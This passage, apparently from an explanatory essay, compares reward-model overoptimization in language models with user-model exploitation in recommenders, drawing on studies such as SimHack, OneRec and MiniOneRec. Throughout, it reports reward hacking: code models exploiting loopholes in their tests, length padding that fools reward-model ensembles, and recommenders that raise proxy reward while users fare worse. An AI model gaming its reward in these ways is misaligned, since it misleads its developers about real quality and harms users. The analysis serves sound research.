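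In a recommender, noise alone can cause the fall, because predictions for rarely shown items are noisier. In the earlier catalog of 900 popular and 100 rare videos, the prediction errors are 0.05 and 0.3, respectively. Suppose the true watch ratios now vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A video with a predicted watch ratio of 0.7 is probably popular, and its true ratio averages 0.64. A video with a predicted ratio of 1.0 is almost certainly rare, and its true ratio averages 0.55. A policy that replaces the first video with the second raises its simulated return but makes users worse off.

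### What researchers have found since

Direct alignment algorithms train the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that these methods overoptimize too. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

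Researchers have also tested ensembles in the gold-model setup by training several proxies and optimizing a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. This reduced overoptimization, even with 25% label noise. They added the noise to imitate disagreement among human annotators, who agree with one another only about 60 to 75% of the time.

Some newer reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared these critiques with ones written by people. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was still flawed 26% of the time, compared with 44% for a smaller specialized model. The test may be too strict, because it could count a sound critique as flawed if no person happened to write it. Still, a model that picks the right answer for the wrong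 reason may fail once training produces new kinds of answers. Wang and colleagues' remedy includes a second reward model that scores the critiques and keeps updating as training changes them.

Other researchers have tried to predict when hacking will begin. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied language models trained to write code with rewards from automated tests that had known loopholes. It defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled solutions exploit a loophole. Models that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach this point sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all affected when hacking began.

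SimHack uses ten training runs of a small model to learn how hacking spreads, then simulates runs of a larger one. Its predictions of the median onset of hacking were off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the larger model. Deng and colleagues also used it to find a problem order that let training run 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

A hand-written test with a loophole is more like the exit rule in simulated sessions than like a learned reward model. Applying SimHack to user-model exploitation would be harder, because nobody can tell that a recommended video is overrated without a real user's response, whereas a detector can identify a hack from the code alone. The gap between the simulated return and the return under a separate evaluation model could perhaps replace the detector.

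### Matching the parts

| Part | Recommender | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned stand-in for people | User model, fitted to logged responses | Reward model, fitted to comparisons |
| Source of past behavior | Logging policy | Starting model |
| Penalty for uncertainty | Disagreement or predicted variance | Disagreement among reward models |
| Penalty for distance | Closeness to the logs | KL divergence from the starting model |
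| Measure of real quality | True return | Gold score or human judgment |

The first row is the closest match because in both cases the learned model can be accurate on its own data but wrong about what the policy chooses.

The second row matches less well. Language-model developers have the starting model, so they can calculate the exact probability it gives any answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained their proxies on pairs of the policy's own answers, so staying near the starting model also means staying near the data. A platform's logs usually come from a mixture of recommenders whose probabilities nobody recorded. A recommendation policy often starts from random settings rather than a copy of the logging policy, so there may be no good starting point to return to.

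Because of this difference, a validation score can be less informative for a recommender than for a language model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well. Their test used the best of 1,000 answers from the starting model, all of which resemble the validation data. A recommendation policy can move entirely to videos that accounted for one in 10,000 logged views, and a validation score barely reflects the user model's errors on those videos.

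Recommenders also have a fixed catalog, so researchers can count how often each item appears in the logs. A language model has too many possible answers to list, and a long answer will almost never have appeared before, so counts are useless. Researchers have to estimate uncertainty from an ensemble or some measure of distance instead.

Recommendation is also harder because a session involves a series of decisions. An error in the user model changes the next state and so can carry over to later decisions, which cannot happen in the gold-model experiments, where each prompt gets one answer and one score. The gold model's scoring also stays fixed, whereas a user's enjoyment of a cooking video depends on how many the policy has just shown her.

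Recommenders have one large advantage, which is that users keep responding after deployment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula to estimate the value of fresh feedback. Suppose developers train in *k* rounds, each covering a distance of *d*/*k*, and fit a new reward model before every round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gain in the gold score is

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

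With the invented values above, one round of distance 8 gives a gold score of 0.67, while four rounds of distance 2 give 4 × 0.72 = 2.89. This is a prediction from the formula, not an experimental result, and it must fail for very large *k*. But it suggests that a platform could gain more from frequent small updates than from a better penalty. Human comparisons are expensive, while a large video app records millions of new responses every day.

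### Do ensembles of reward models share errors?

Reward models that share an error can all give a bad answer a high score, just as user models that all leave out boredom will all give a high score to a tenth dance video in a row. Suppose five reward models were trained on comparisons in which longer answers were usually better, and each now adds between 0.10 and 0.12 points per 100 words. Padding an answer with 2,000 words then raises its scores by 2.0 to 2.4 points. Even if we take the most cautious option and use the lowest of the five scores, the padding still adds at least 2.0 points.

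Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention seeing this problem in other experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Tests in the gold-model setup count only errors that the gold model does not share. The success of ensembles in those tests is therefore good evidence that they help with noise, but weak evidence that they help with a flaw common to all the reward models.

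The flaw is easier to fix in a reward model than in DeepFM. A reward model takes the whole answer as input, so it could learn when length stops helping from more comparisons between long and short answers. DeepFM will not learn about boredom from more data until researchers change the model.

### Do closeness penalties narrow the output?

An uncertainty penalty can concentrate recommendations on popular items. A KL penalty instead depends on how probable an output was in the starting model, regardless of how accurately the reward model scores it. If a policy always gives the same output, and that output had probability *p* in the starting model, the KL divergence is log(1/*p*).

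If the old recommender is the starting model and the penalty is 0.1 per unit of divergence, always showing a video that had a 1% share incurs a penalty of 0.46, compared with 0.92 for a video that had a 0.01% share. The rarer video would need a predicted watch ratio 0.46 higher than the other's to make up for its larger penalty, even if its prediction were perfectly accurate.

Dropping outputs increases the divergence much less than adding new ones. A policy that drops half of the starting model's outputs, measured by probability, and keeps the rest in the same proportions has a divergence of only log 2, or about 0.69. A limit on divergence therefore does little to stop a language model from settling into one style of answer if that style was already common.

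But a KL penalty does not favor narrowing for its own sake. The policy that maximizes the average reward minus λ times the divergence is

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\lambda}$$

If two outputs have the same reward, a policy that maximizes reward with a KL penalty keeps them in their original proportions. A policy that maximizes reward with an uncertainty penalty would always choose the more certain one. A KL penalty therefore tends to preserve the original concentration, whereas an uncertainty penalty can increase it.

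It is less clear whether a KL penalty improves real quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty acted like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Where the two problems meet

A *generative recommender* is a single network that writes the code of the next item, much as a language model writes words. The code is usually about three tokens long, and the first token corresponds to a broad category. Engineers train the network to predict the items in the logs, so it starts by imitating the platform's older recommenders. Many then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to user behavior. For example, Kuaishou's shopping service uses the ranking model already running on its site as the reward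 model, according to *OneMall* (2026).

In such a system the reward model is a user model, and the starting model approximates the logging policy. The network generates a group of items for one user, the reward model scores them, and training makes the items with above-average scores more likely. Each item usually receives its own reward, so training does not involve planning over a session.

The clearest sign of overoptimization comes from *MiniOneRec* (2025), an open-source system. It normally rewards the network for predicting the item the user chose next, and penalizes wrong items more when the network ranks them highly. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the ranking part of the reward with scores from SASRec, an older recommender whose settings stayed fixed. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the researchers suspect reward hacking.

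SASRec was a weak basis for judging recommendations. On one of the two datasets, its top ten suggestions included the user's next choice 10.9% of the time, compared with 15.9% for the full version of MiniOneRec. Accuracy here is measured by next-item prediction, which has the weaknesses described earlier, but these seem unlikely to explain what the researchers call a significant decline.

Kuaishou's own system shows a milder version of this problem. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the reward was the predicted chance that a user would watch a video. The test compared training on items generated by the original network with training on items from the latest version. Using the latest version raised the predicted reward by 5.6% but raised time spent in the app by only 0.04%, less than half of what Kuaishou considers significant. The report attributes this "slight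 reward hacking" to an imperfect reward. Watch time rose by 0.8%, so some of the improvement was real.

Reinforcement learning also added less when the network could generate more candidates, because the extra candidates had already produced most of the available gain. With 32 candidates per request, reinforcement learning raised the predicted reward by 8.1% and time in the app by 0.49%. With 512, it raised the predicted reward by 2.1% and time in the app by 0.09%, while watch time fell by 0.4%.

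OneRec has no KL penalty. Its engineers rely on continued training on logged behavior, alongside reinforcement learning, to keep the network stable. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of training to limit reward hacking. It also makes the reward less sensitive to extreme scores by having a frozen reward model rank 32 candidates, then giving the top five a reward of 1 and the rest 0. A greatly overrated item therefore earns no more than a slightly overrated one that also reaches the top five, although it still earns the full reward.

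Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that not every decline in accuracy comes from exploiting the reward model. In repeated runs, they counted 88 collapses in accuracy, 75 of which included a sudden drop within a single round of training. They trace the collapses to the update rule, whose updates can grow without limit for items with below-average scores. With their own rule, which limits these updates, training against the frozen reward model raised the top-ten hit rate on a dataset of toy purchases from 5.7% to 7.9%.

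### Replacing the reward model with real feedback

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) calls reward models "susceptible to reward hacking" and introduces rewards based on what users did. The system compares the time a user spent on a video with the time that user spent on earlier videos of similar length. The top quarter of responses earn a reward of +1, explicit dislikes earn −1, and training ignores the rest. Kuaishou compared the two kinds of reward in a live test. The figures are changes relative to the first OneRec:

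| Measure | Reward model | Real feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the main app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes in the main app | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments in the main app | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Time in the Lite app | +0.16% | +0.21% | +0.21% |
| Comments in the Lite app | +11.3% | +4.0% | +7.0% |

This is weak evidence that the reward model was being exploited. Real feedback led by only 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points on time spent in the app, and it was far behind on likes and comments. The two rewards also measured different things, because the reward model combined several goals while the feedback reward depended mainly on viewing time.

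Another experiment in the report is better evidence for real feedback. Both groups used the feedback reward and about the same number of samples. One group learned only from videos recommended by the older system. The other also learned from responses to OneRec's own recommendations, which provide a correction that offline training lacks. In the main app, comments fell by 5.0% and the number of videos viewed fell by 0.9% in the first group, while in the second they rose by 6.4% and 0.7%.

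The shopping company JD.com also dropped its reward model. *OxygenREC-v2* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the gold-model experiments and argues that a ranking model misjudges items unlike those in its training data. The company's new recommender is instead rewarded for matching the items that users went on to click or buy. Its top 512 suggestions included at least one such item 44.1% of the time, compared with 43.1% for a version trained on a ranking model's scores.

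Most of this difference probably comes from the new system's better initial training, which by itself raised the figure from 43.2% to 43.8%. A reward for matching the logs is hard to exploit, but like a next-item test, it gives no credit for recommending items better than the logged ones.

Training on real feedback does not prevent the Matthew effect either. The version of OneRec-V2 that Kuaishou deployed used no reward model in its reinforcement learning. When it handled all requests for a test group, views of new videos fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in the Lite app. One likely cause is that a new video has no responses to learn from. The network's design had also changed, and the test does not separate the two causes.
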